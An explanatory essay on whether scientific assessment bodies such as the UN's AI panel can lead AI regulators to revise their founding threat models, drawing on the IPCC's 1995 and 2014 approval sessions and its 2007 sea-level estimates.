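# Can independent scientific panels make AI regulators revise their view of the risks?

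## How a scientific finding could change what a regulator guards against

A scientific assessment body is a group of experts who review existing research for decision-makers, at the request of governments or international organisations, but have no power to make rules. Two international bodies of this kind now work on artificial intelligence. One, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The report reviews the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks or that developers can adapt to do so. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body. The General Assembly appointed its 40 experts in February 2026.

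Legislators have been writing AI laws, each based on a view of the danger that can go out of date. When that happens, an assessment body might help the regulator notice and change course, or officials might set its reports aside and enforce the law as before. The AI panels are too new to show which is more likely, but scientific assessments of climate change have a much longer record.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008). It has 195 member states and does no original research. Hundreds of experts write its reviews of the published science, which appear every five to seven years and need the member states' approval, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). Bomzan's *Suspended 65th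 session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026) gives the titles of the three working groups' reports as "The Physical Science Basis", "Impacts, Adaptation and Vulnerability" and "Mitigation of Climate Change". Each report has a short summary for policymakers, and a synthesis report combines the three. The IPCC has completed six of these cycles and has begun the seventh without a timetable. In December 2026 governments agreed a budget for the coming year but again put off deciding when the reports will appear, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

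### Founding framings and threat models

Legislators base a law or institution on a founding framing, which is an account of what the danger is and where it arises. A threat model is a regulator's more practical working list of who or what could cause harm, how, and which signs would show it.

Suppose a law places testing duties on any developer who trains a model with more than a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act contains a threshold of this kind. The drafters use computation as a proxy for danger because they assume that models trained with more of it are more capable, and that more capable models are more dangerous. They therefore focus on the training run. This founding framing leads to a threat model in which the actors to watch are the few companies that can pay for very large training runs, the route to harm is the release of a very capable model, and the warning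 sign is the amount of computation used, which a company can report before anyone has tested the model.

A regulator's focus on training compute is only as good as the link between training compute and danger, and that link may be weakening. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, summarises a review that an international committee of experts produces every five years. The committee thinks limits on data and compute are shifting the frontier towards reasoning and "inference-time compute", the computation a model uses while it works on an answer. A developer might then get a more capable system from the same training run, with no change in the training compute reported to the regulator. A training-compute threshold could still be worth keeping, since training compute is easy to measure and can be known early. But a regulator who tracked nothing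 else would learn late about dangers from other sources.

### Three sizes of revision

The smallest revision a regulator can make in response to an awkward finding is to change a number. For example, it could lower a threshold if models just under it turn out to be more capable than the drafters expected. A larger revision adds a risk to the list. A law written with biological weapons in mind might also come to cover large-scale manipulation of voters, and developers would then have another set of tests to run. In both cases, the regulator still examines the model and its training.

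A scientific finding changes a regulator's view of the risks most when it changes where the regulator thinks the danger arises. The UN panel made such a finding in September 2026, when it concluded that the governance challenge is moving from AI models to AI agents, systems that plan and use tools to act towards a goal with little human supervision. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel warned that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders. If the panel is right, the training run is no longer the obvious place to look for danger. A regulator would also have to ask what tools an agent has, which networks it can reach, and who is watching it.

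Political scientists have a similar scale. *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall, 1993) sorts changes in British economic policy between 1970 and 1989 into three orders. In a first-order change, officials alter the setting of an instrument, such as the minimum lending rate. In a second-order change, they alter the instrument itself, as when the Treasury introduced cash limits on public spending in 1976, but their goals remain much the same. In a third-order change, the settings, the instruments and the ranking of goals all change. Hall's example is the move from Keynesian to monetarist policy, most abrupt after Margaret Thatcher's election in 1979, when inflation displaced unemployment as policymakers' main concern. The second order fits AI rules only loosely, because a regulator can add a risk to its list without changing its instruments. The third fits closely, because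 it involves a change in what Hall calls a policy paradigm, the framework of ideas policymakers use to understand what kind of problem they face, and a law's founding framing serves the same purpose.

Hall found that civil servants and central bank officials led the small changes, to policy settings and instruments, largely because they were dissatisfied with how earlier policy had worked. Neither they nor the economics profession led the large change, the turn to monetarism, and most British economists remained Keynesian throughout. Keynesianism could not explain some events, above all inflation and unemployment rising together. Forecasts and improvised remedies failed, the Treasury lost its near-monopoly of authority, and the Conservatives, who also found monetarism politically attractive, won an election. Hall's explanation is that supporters of rival paradigms cannot agree on a body of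 data that would decide between them, because each paradigm has its own account of how the world works.

This precedent is discouraging for a scientific panel. The panel can document the anomalies, but by Hall's account expert opinion does not settle such a contest, and in the British case most expert opinion was on the losing side. Small changes also do not automatically add up to a large one. A regulator could lower a compute threshold every year for a decade and never ask whether training is the right thing to measure. However, Hall's evidence for third-order change comes from one episode in one country, and other scholars dispute whether a change of paradigm requires a prior shift in who holds authority.

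### The route from finding to revision

Between a scientific finding and a changed rule lie at least five steps.

1. The question has to fall within the body's mandate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN panel, confines it to the non-military domain, so a finding about autonomous weapons could not set out from there.
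2. The finding has to survive drafting and review. Under the principles that the IPCC (1998) adopted in Vienna and has amended several times since, both experts and governments review the documents, and the Panel is to use "all best endeavours" to reach consensus. The principles also provide for differing scientific views to appear in the text.
3. Governments have to receive it. In the IPCC this is a formal act: a working group's conclusions do not count as official IPCC views until the member states accept them in a plenary meeting. The UN panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties.
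4. Someone has to answer it. The resolution on the UN panel "encourages" UN agencies to take the panel's contributions into consideration. It places no duty on any government or regulator to reply.
5. The regulator has to have the legal power to change course. An agency that can adjust a threshold by its own order may be unable to replace the threshold with a rule about something else, and may have to wait for a legislature.

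The final step is harder when the revision is larger. Changing a number may take only an official's signature, but adopting a new account of the danger will often require a new law.

Some invented figures show how much the length of the route matters. Suppose that a finding has a 70% chance of getting through each step, and that the steps have nothing to do with one another. The chance of getting through all of them is

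0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%, although no single step looks like much of an obstacle. Now suppose that a parliament creates a duty to respond, a legal obligation on the regulator to answer an expert finding whether or not it accepts it, and that the chance of an answer rises from 70% to 95%. The total becomes 0.7⁴ × 0.95, or about 23%. That is a gain of six percentage points, and a modest one, because the other four steps stay as they were. Where one of those four is very weak the duty achieves almost nothing. If the regulator had only a 10% chance of holding the necessary legal power, the total would be about 2% without the duty and 3% with it.

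The steps depend on one another, though, so multiplying their chances can give the wrong total. If a single cause, such as a government's general attitude to regulation, decided all five, the chance of getting through would be 70%. If success at some steps tended to go with failure at others, the chance could be lower, even zero. Any total between zero and 70% is possible with each step at 70%. A duty to respond might also change the other figures, because governments that know a finding will force a public reply have more reason to fight over its wording. If this cut the chance of surviving drafting from 70% to 52%, the whole gain would disappear.

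The calculation also leaves out time. A panel that reports every year gets more attempts than one that reports every six, but a finding may take several years to get through all the steps. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the UN panel itself has warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence is clear. The calculation doesn't distinguish good findings from bad ones either. If every step had a 100% chance of success, a mistaken finding would make it into law as easily as a sound one, which is a reason to want some resistance at the drafting stage.

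### How much force a finding has

Saying that someone has to answer a scientific finding can mean very different things. At its weakest, it means only that officials read the finding and do as they think best. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act is sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Less than three weeks earlier, the UN panel had announced that the traditional model of safeguarding was unravelling. Virkkunen may be right about the Act, and she may not have had the panel's work in mind. Either way, the panel's terms of reference did not require her to explain why that work left the EU's view unchanged.

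A finding has more force when it can embarrass a minister. Once it is public, journalists and opposition politicians can ask the minister why nothing has happened, and litigants can cite it in court. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* notes that international courts have cited IPCC reports in their rulings. How much pressure a finding can create depends on its wording. If drafters hedge it so heavily that any policy would be consistent with it, nobody can hold a minister to it.

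A law can require the regulator to open an inquiry, hold a hearing or publish a reply by a set deadline after a panel reports a finding. Under this kind of duty to respond, the regulator can still refuse to act on the finding, but it must give written reasons that other people can check. It loses that freedom only if the finding is binding. For instance, a statute could automatically extend testing duties to models below the compute threshold once a panel certifies that those models can do a certain kind of damage. Ordinary assessment bodies don't have this power. If a legislature granted it, the experts would in effect be making the rule, and companies and governments would have strong reasons to fight over who sat on the panel.

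### Relevant to policy without prescribing it

Most assessment bodies avoid rule-making on principle. The IPCC (2010) describes its goal as providing "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" information. Its governing principles also say that reports should be neutral on policy, although authors may need to deal objectively with factors relevant to particular policies. The General Assembly borrowed this formula for the UN's AI panel, whose annual report is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

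In practice the rule favours conditional statements. Authors may write that holding warming below a given level would require emissions to fall at a given rate, but not that governments ought to hold it there. This lets governments accept the science without committing themselves to a policy, and gives scientists some protection against accusations of doing politics.

The line between describing risks and prescribing policy is harder to find in a real document. For the IPCC's third assessment, in 2001, authors drew the "burning embers" diagram, in which bands of deepening colour showed how the risk of various impacts grew with temperature. They meant to leave governments to judge how much warming was dangerous. A reviewer for the United States government objected that even implying that the evidence could support such a judgement came too close to prescribing policy. Other reviewers thought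 the diagram was far too conservative about when dangerous impacts might begin. Some scholars conclude that claiming neutrality is misleading, because the choice of which questions and options to assess already favours some policies over others.

A panel barred from prescribing policy can still question the view of risk on which a law was founded. It could not tell legislators to repeal a compute threshold, but it could report that serious incidents had come from systems below the threshold, or that the harm had arisen from an agent's tools and network access and not from the size of its training run. These findings are descriptive, but an official who would prefer not to hear them can still call them prescriptive, and that objection carries weight in a body where governments review or approve the text.

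### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

The best-known explanation of why decision-makers use some assessments and ignore others comes from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002). It argues that the people who are to use information need to see it as salient, credible and legitimate. Information is salient if it bears on choices they actually face and arrives in time, credible if they think it scientifically sound, and legitimate if they think the process behind it was fair and took account of their interests and circumstances. The group's journal article the following year, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), found that efforts to bring science to bear on policy are more likely to work when they strengthen all three attributes at once. The article drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*,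 a later discussion of how to communicate during volcanic crises.

Each attribute must reach a minimum level, and more of one does not make up for too little of another. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which addressed questions of little interest to its main audience, the countries in the biodiversity convention. Those countries largely ignored it. The early IPCC had too little legitimacy. Its founders had taken great care to make it credible, through peer review and the vetting of participants, but developing countries began to ask why so few of their own scientists and concerns were included.

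Steps that strengthen one attribute often weaken another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has tainted the science. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement can compromise a panel's credibility, while complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant. Bringing in more countries or interest groups makes a process fairer, but can widen the question until it no longer helps any particular regulator.

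The attributes can also increase together, and the clearest case in Cash and colleagues concerns groundwater. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state water managers told modellers what they wanted to know about the local aquifer, such as how a cap on pumping would affect its depletion. Federal and university scientists built the models under peer review, and a local water district and a county adviser relayed questions and answers between the two groups. By the late 1990s, local managers in parts of Texas were ready to regulate pumping, but they had no close ties to the scientists and so had nothing to convince their constituents with.

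The Nebraska case is good evidence that go-betweens help people use science. It is less certain whether they could help change the framing a regulator was founded on, because the users in Nebraska had already defined the problem when they came to the modellers. They wanted to know how fast the water was running out and what would slow the loss. A panel that tells a regulator it has been measuring the wrong thing is answering a question the regulator did not ask, so on this account of salience the panel starts at a disadvantage.

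## Governments editing the summary: the IPCC in 1995 and 2014

Before the IPCC publishes a summary for policymakers, delegates from its member states must agree to every sentence, a procedure known as line-by-line approval. Supporters argue that a government finds it hard to disown a text it has agreed to word by word. Critics answer that governments use the procedure to remove whatever others might later hold against them. Some of the best evidence for each side comes from two meetings, in Madrid in 1995 and in Berlin in 2014.

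### From draft to approved text

The scientists who co-chair an IPCC working group are responsible for drafting its summary, under procedures the Panel first adopted in 1999 (IPCC 2013). According to *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes 2024), they usually recruit two authors from each chapter to help. Experts and governments comment on an early draft. Governments then send written comments on a later draft, and the authors have roughly two weeks to revise it before the delegates meet. The authors can often tell from these comments which passages will be contentious.

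The approval session lasts about five days. The passage under discussion appears on a screen, and its authors sit on the podium with the chair to explain the evidence and answer questions. Delegates propose changes. If they can't agree, the chair moves the dispute elsewhere. A few objectors may form a huddle, an informal talk at the back of the room or in a corridor. A larger dispute goes to a contact group, which has its own room and two government chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. There, authors and delegates rewrite the passage together, and delegates sometimes send a photograph of the new wording home or call a minister for instructions. The passage then returns to the plenary, where a sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it. De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that if the talks fail, the meeting can record the disagreement in a footnote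 or in its minutes, or delete the passage.

The authors' main protection is that the summary has to agree with the chapters behind it. When a delegate proposes a change, the authors say whether the chapters support it. The written rules only call for the meeting to consult them, but De Pryck notes that the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without their consent, so in practice they hold a veto. They can use it to keep out a sentence that the chapters don't support, but not to stop governments from deleting one that the chapters do support, because a summary with something missing still agrees with the chapters.

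Governments "accept" the full report rather than editing it as they do the summary. The IPCC (2024) explains acceptance as agreeing that the report gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, without discussing it line by line. The authors remain responsible for the chapters, and the cover of each report must carry the words "but not approved in detail". After acceptance, authors may make only minor editorial corrections and changes that make a chapter consistent with the summary, and they must list the consistency changes in writing. A summary that governments have negotiated can therefore lead to changes in the chapters that are its evidence.

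### Madrid, 1995

A change of this kind led to a public row over the IPCC's second assessment. The first assessment, five years earlier, had been far more cautious about whether people were changing the climate. In November 1995 about 100 government representatives met in Madrid to approve the summary of the physical science. Ben Santer, an American climate researcher, was the convening lead author of chapter 8, on detecting climate change and identifying its causes. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, he and other lead authors had to persuade the delegates that the science supported a finding of human influence, and their most vocal opponent was Mohammad Al-Sabban, a Saudi petroleum ministry official.

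Hughes recounts that the Saudi delegation objected repeatedly and exchanged notes with the industry lobbyist Don Pearlman. When authors and delegates formed a smaller group to work out acceptable wording, the Saudis stayed away. In the plenary, Al-Sabban then raised a series of objections to the group's text. Santer lost his temper and told him the Saudis could have brought these points to the group. Al-Sabban replied that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion".

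Accounts of how the deadlock ended differ. According to Hughes, Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection to avoid a footnote naming it as the only dissenter. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against climate science, reports that the Saudis and Kuwaitis gave way once a Kenyan scientist backed the wording. *Revisiting the IPCC's "Discernible Human Influence" Finding* gives much of the credit to Bert Bolin, who chaired the IPCC. After three days of what The Independent's *Global warming is here, experts agree* called torturous negotiation, the delegates approved the sentence "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

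Santer then revised chapter 8. He told Physics Today that he spent the two days after the meeting going through comments received since 9 October and changing the text. He delivered the changes before the full IPCC met in Rome on 11–15 December. The following June, Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that he had never witnessed a more "disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". Critics pointed to deleted sentences, including one stating that no study had quantified the greenhouse effect in the observed data. They also complained that some of the new language resembled the summary that governments had just negotiated.

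The newspaper printed Santer's reply on 25 June but left out the names of the 40 lead authors and contributors who had signed it with him. He and his defenders said that he had made the changes himself and that IPCC procedure required him to respond to comments from governments and scientists. The IPCC's chairman and the working group's co-chairmen wrote separately that the accusations were "completely without foundation".

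Seitz was right that the chapter changed after governments had settled the summary, but his case for calling this corruption was weaker. The loudest political pressure in Madrid had been for a weaker finding, and Santer said he clarified the chapter because some people there seemed to be deliberately misinterpreting it. The US Department of Energy notes that the finding has since been repeatedly confirmed by later assessments and by "fingerprint" studies, which compare the observed pattern of warming with the patterns that different causes would produce. A poor procedure can still produce a sound finding, though, and in 1996 people who had not been in Madrid could not easily tell whether Santer had clarified his chapter or changed it to match a diplomatic text.

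### Berlin, 2014

Working Group III, which assesses ways of cutting emissions, met in Berlin on 7–12 April 2014 to approve its summary for the fifth assessment (IISD, 2014). Many of the delegates were also working on the talks that led to the Paris Agreement.

The main dispute was over how to group countries. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had set emission targets only for developed countries. The draft summary instead sorted countries by income and graphed the emissions of each group. Such a graph makes it easy to see how much emissions have grown in developing countries that have become richer, which raises the question of whether those countries should now accept targets too.

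Governments had signalled their positions in their written comments. In one comment, which Hughes aligns with the developed countries, the commenter disputed a statement that those countries bear much of the causal responsibility for climate change, arguing that developing countries had produced 48% of cumulative emissions between 1850 and 2010. The Chinese government wanted the summary to include historical emissions per head, which make countries with large populations look much less responsible. Both sets of figures on past emissions could be correct.

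A contact group worked on the problem over three days without reaching agreement. The delegates then deleted four figures (by Hughes's count), all the related paragraphs, and the references to the relevant parts of the full report. Those who opposed the income groups said they worried that policymakers would use the summary in the treaty negotiations.

The economist Robert Stavins, who had co-led the chapter on international cooperation, lost about two-thirds of his section of the summary at the same session. In an open letter to the co-chairs, *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, he complained of "an irreconcilable conflict of interest", because many delegates were negotiators in the talks that the section assessed. He wrote that in some cases one or two countries had been able to force the removal of a sentence. In a follow-up, *Understanding the IPCC*, he explained that governments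 had found the deleted text inconsistent with their negotiating positions and had not questioned its scientific validity. The three co-chairs replied in *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014) that his questions were "relevant and important".

IPCC rules let a meeting record an objection in a footnote and move on, although Stavins wrote that under them one country's dissent can halt the whole process. In Madrid, the prospect of such a footnote was apparently enough to make Saudi Arabia back down. But the threat works best on a government that stands alone. In Berlin, large blocs were divided over income groups, and the co-chairs had to finish the summary by the end of the week.

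That July the journal *Science* ran a series of articles about the session, as the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014) records. The articles included the deleted figures. Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi wrote one of them. In another, Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha described country grouping as "perhaps the single most contentious issue" because of its link to national commitments under the new treaty. The finding remained public in the report's chapters but no longer appeared in the summary that ministers and journalists read.

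### What delegates add and what they cut

Most approval sessions are less dramatic. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared the drafts that governments reviewed with the final texts of all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. Every summary grew, with increases ranging from 17% to 53%. In the fifth assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 to 10,518 words.

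They also examined every change to Working Group II's 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change, and assigned one or two purposes to each of the 886 revisions. Authors had made 598 of these before the plenary in response to written comments, mostly for clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. The other 288, made during the plenary, were more often meant to make the text relevant to policy, add examples or adjust the emphasis and balance of a judgement. On this evidence, governments expand and explain a summary much more than they censor it.

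However, one of the four researchers, Chris Field, had co-chaired Working Group II, according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, so the team was judging changes to a text he had overseen. They acknowledged this and argued that their familiarity with the revisions helped them identify the reasons. None of their eleven categories covers protecting a national interest, so a change made for that reason would have to count as something else, such as "emphasis" or "balance". They also started from the draft sent to governments, so they could not detect anything the authors had already left out to avoid a fight. De Pryck thinks such self-censorship occurs. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on one co-author's experience as an IPCC lead author, likewise suggests that writers may avoid clear statements after repeated rounds of criticism.

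Overall length is a poor guide to what a summary has lost. The Berlin summary grew by 27% despite the deletions. Hughes reports that Working Group III's next summary, in 2022, went from 31 pages to 53 during approval, and she suspects that some governments wanted to make its message harder to spread. Mach and colleagues had interpreted growth as added explanation. The ratio of words deleted to words added is more revealing. For six of the eight summaries Mach and colleagues studied, delegates and authors deleted between 7 and 17 words for every 100 they added. The figure was 33 for Berlin and 47 for Working Group II in 2007, another session known to have been bad-tempered. Political tension may have caused the cuts, although Mach and colleagues point out that heavy rewriting before a session could also have caused the tension.

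They counted the words in several politically sensitive passages of the fifth assessment before and after approval. Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which appears in the table below, sets the goal of preventing dangerous interference with the climate.

| Passage | Summary | Words before | Words after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Observed rise in temperature | Working Group I | 132 | 217 |
| Variation between decades, including the warming "hiatus" | Working Group I | 54 | 128 |
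| Cumulative emissions | Working Group I | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | Working Group II | 113 | 259 |
| Box on Article 2 | Working Group II | 445 | 593 |
| Approaches to mitigation, including ethics | Working Group III | 911 | 1,027 |
| International cooperation | Working Group III | 677 | 233 |
| Box on Article 2 | Synthesis report | 156 | 0 |

Findings in physical science survived and grew, even when powerful governments disliked them. The passage on cumulative emissions is a good test because it supports the idea of a carbon budget, a limit on the total carbon dioxide that people can emit if warming is to stay below a given level. *Changing climate change*, a study of how that idea entered the IPCC's reports, describes opposition from China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil at the approval session in September 2013. Delegates reportedly left the passage until last. The scientists who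 wrote the supporting chapter had expected resistance and had prepared it sentence by sentence. The approved passage implied a limit on the world's emissions but did not divide it among countries.

Governments in Berlin made their heaviest cuts to material that sorted countries into groups or assessed agreements between them. They cut less on ethics than one might expect, although the philosopher John Broome, an author of the fifth assessment, has recalled that they came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis report and became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign. The subject alone does not determine the outcome, since one box on Article 2 grew by a third and another disappeared. Mach and colleagues think that how chairs manage a session also makes a difference.

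The Madrid sentence also strengthened the basis of a treaty governments had already signed, since the 1992 UN climate convention rested on the understanding that human emissions could change the climate. The Berlin graphs instead called into question the Kyoto Protocol's division between countries with targets and countries without. Two episodes are not enough to establish a pattern, but they suggest that findings have the most trouble getting through line-by-line approval when they would make governments reopen the basis of a treaty.

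There is a case for giving governments that power. Hughes calculates that 60% of the authors who drafted the working groups' summaries for the fifth and sixth assessments came from 14 countries, most of them wealthy. Approval gives other countries one of their few chances to challenge how those authors describe the problem. Grouping countries by income was also a choice, and grouping them by past emissions per head, for example, would have implied different obligations.

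### Whether approval binds governments

In 2009 Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN summit that governments had approved its latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". De Pryck says governments are generally expected not to question an approved statement in other international negotiations. Approval seems to make it harder for governments to back away from a statement later. Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting* reports that in March 2023 Saudi Arabia asked delegates to delete "adverse" from a reference to observed adverse impacts. Denmark and Chile objected that this language was already approved, and the word stayed.

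A government can still approve a summary and then distance itself from it. In 2018 the United States joined the consensus on the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, but asked for the meeting's record to state that it did not endorse all the findings. At the UN climate talks two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed "welcoming" the report. Their opposition shows that approving a summary gives governments only limited ownership of it. But the American request for a disclaimer suggests that officials expected others to treat approval as endorsement. The three days that delegates in Berlin spent fighting over graphs also suggest that they could not safely ignore the graphs once approved.

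Some governments take a much larger part in negotiating the text than others. The European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions that Hughes counted in the three working-group sessions of the sixth assessment. Of the 177 countries that had attended at least one approval of a synthesis report, 104 typically sent a single delegate, who could not be in two contact groups at once. These governments have had little chance to shape the consensus they are party to.

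Even an active delegation may fail to convey the findings to the legislators who would have to change the law. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* found that British legislators misjudged one of the IPCC's main messages, although Britain's government has been among the most active in the IPCC since its early years.

Contributors to *Science* disagreed about the remedy. Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi wanted to give more prominence to the chapters and technical summaries, where governments have less opportunity to tone down the language. This would have kept the income graphs in view, but in documents that governments had not approved line by line and could more easily dismiss. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha wanted scientists to keep working out the summary with governments, and Mach and colleagues agree that authors who understand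 the political implications of a finding can often present it in a form that survives approval. The UN's AI panel has no line-by-line approval because its founders wanted it to be independent of governments, as the Council on Foreign Relations explains. Governments therefore cannot delete its findings, but they have not endorsed them either.

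## What consensus left out: the IPCC's sea-level estimates

Scientists can leave a danger out of a summary even when governments don't make them. In 2007 the IPCC's fourth assessment projected that the sea would rise by between 0.18 and 0.59 metres by the 2090s. That range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the ocean, a process that could eventually raise the sea by several metres. The chapter behind the summary also left it out, so government delegates had not cut it. The scientists who wrote the chapter did not think anyone could yet put a defensible number on the process.

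### A total with a part missing

The sea rises when its water warms and expands, and when ice on land melts or slides into it. The authors of the 2007 chapter on projections estimated each contribution separately for six scenarios of future emissions. For the highest scenario, IPCC (2007) gives these ranges for the rise between 1980–1999 and 2090–2099:

| Contribution | Range (metres) |
|---|---:|
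| Expansion of warming water | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| Mountain glaciers and ice caps | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Greenland, surface melting and snowfall | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Antarctica, surface melting and snowfall | −0.14 to −0.03 |
| Ice flow continuing at recent rates | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| **Total** | **0.26 to 0.59** |
| Extra if ice flow speeds up as the world warms (not in the total) | −0.01 to 0.17 |

Antarctica's surface figure is negative because the authors expected extra snow to pile up there. The total's range is narrower than the sum of the parts' ranges because the uncertainties are largely independent, so the parts are unlikely to all reach their highest values together.

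The last row was only an illustration. No model linked warming to faster ice flow, so the IPCC assumed that the two might grow in proportion. In the summary for policymakers, it mentioned the possible extra 0.1 to 0.2 metres, added that "larger values cannot be excluded", and said that these effects were too poorly understood for it to give an upper bound. A careful reader of the summary could therefore see that 0.59 metres was not a maximum.

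The IPCC had good reason to distrust its models. In the decade before the report, researchers had watched parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet change much faster than the models predicted. Some experts thought this was a short-term fluctuation, and the Kangerdlugssuaq glacier in Greenland shows why they might have been right. According to Scientific American, about 80% of the recent increase in its discharge came in a single year, after which it stabilised, so extrapolating from that year would have given a badly wrong estimate.

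In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues describe four options the IPCC had. It could have used the existing ice-sheet models and attached warnings, tried several simpler methods and shown all the results, or presented the part it could calculate as a probable lower bound. It chose the fourth option, which was to publish that part as its main range and explain in words what was left out.

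### How readers came to see a complete range

The summary's table listed the sea-level projections beside the temperature projections, and a hurried reader could easily take the two columns for the same kind of estimate. The temperature column was headed "likely range", which in IPCC usage means at least a two-in-three chance. The sea-level column was headed "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", and the IPCC had not assessed the likelihood of those ranges.

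The previous assessment, in 2001, had given a top figure of 88 centimetres. Some newspapers reported that the IPCC had now cut its projection to 59 centimetres, which RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, called incorrect. The IPCC attributed the narrower ranges mainly to better information about some of the contributions to sea-level rise, and calculated that its 2001 ranges would have been similar if it had treated uncertainty in the same way then. But the main range narrowed even though many specialists had become less sure about the ice sheets since 2001.

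*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) uses interviews and IPCC documents to explain why the IPCC's 2007 report gave no estimate for West Antarctica, either to 2100 or in the longer term. In 2001, IPCC authors had judged the ice sheet stable until 2100 and given a very uncertain figure for its possible long-term disintegration. New observations then undermined the first judgement, and the 2007 authors had no agreed replacement. The study attributes the omission mainly to the new data, but also to how the IPCC selected its writing teams and divided the subject among chapters.

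Other authors in the same assessment handled disagreement differently. Working Group II, which covers impacts, published a range for how much the two ice sheets together might add to sea level in the long term and stated how confident it was. Working Group I itself showed a wide spread of results for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. So the IPCC's rules did not require the sea-level authors to leave the disputed part out of their numbers. The climate scientist Judith Curry, an outspoken critic of the IPCC, favored a similar remedy. *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012) quotes the study at length and finds no misconduct, but Curry would have preferred the authors to show every plausible scenario, including rough calculations.

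### Ten experts and three ways to report them

Consensus pressure is the pull towards statements that every author can accept. Its effect is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that a panel asks ten experts for the largest rise in sea level they consider plausible by 2100. All ten accept 0.5 metres from warming water and melting mountain glaciers. They disagree about how much faster-flowing ice could add, and their totals, in metres, are

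0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.5.

The panel could turn these into a published figure in three ways.

| Rule | What the panel publishes | Experts whose own figure is higher |
|---|---|---:|
| Keep only the part all ten accept | Up to 0.5 metres | 9 |
| Take the median | Up to 0.85 metres | 5 |
| Show the whole spread | Upper estimates from 0.5 to 2.5 metres | 0 |

Under the first rule, the estimate leaves out any contribution from faster ice, because one expert thinks it will be zero. A town that built its sea wall for 0.5 metres would be relying on the most optimistic of the ten experts, probably without knowing it.

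If new observations led the three most worried experts to double their figures, the top of the spread would rise from 2.5 to 5 metres. The agreed figure would stay at 0.5 and the median at 0.85, so someone who read only those two figures would not know that any estimates had changed. This matters for any panel that reports by consensus, including the UN's AI panel, because evidence that a regulator is watching the wrong danger will often convince only a few specialists at first.

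Showing the full range of experts' estimates also has problems. One expert with eccentric views can set the top figure, and a minister can pick whichever number suits the policy. Readers also can't tell from the range whether the expert who estimated 2.5 metres has a strong argument.

A real assessment came close to following the first rule. According to Common Dreams (2019), scientists assessing West Antarctica disagreed about whether the ice might disintegrate soon but agreed that it probably would in the long run. They reported the part they agreed on, and readers concluded that the risk was not imminent. The article suggests that assessors may leave out disagreement for fear that even friendly readers would treat their findings as opinions.

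### Whether consensus was to blame

In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that governments now needed a full exploration of uncertainty more than further agreement. In the extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, their main example was sea level, but they also pointed to estimates of how warming would affect the carbon cycle, which came largely from models without permafrost. They cited ozone as a precedent. Before 1985, models of ozone loss left out chemical reactions that most researchers had dismissed, and assessments played down the possibility that the omission mattered. Then observers reported the Antarctic ozone hole, and those reactions turned out to explain it.

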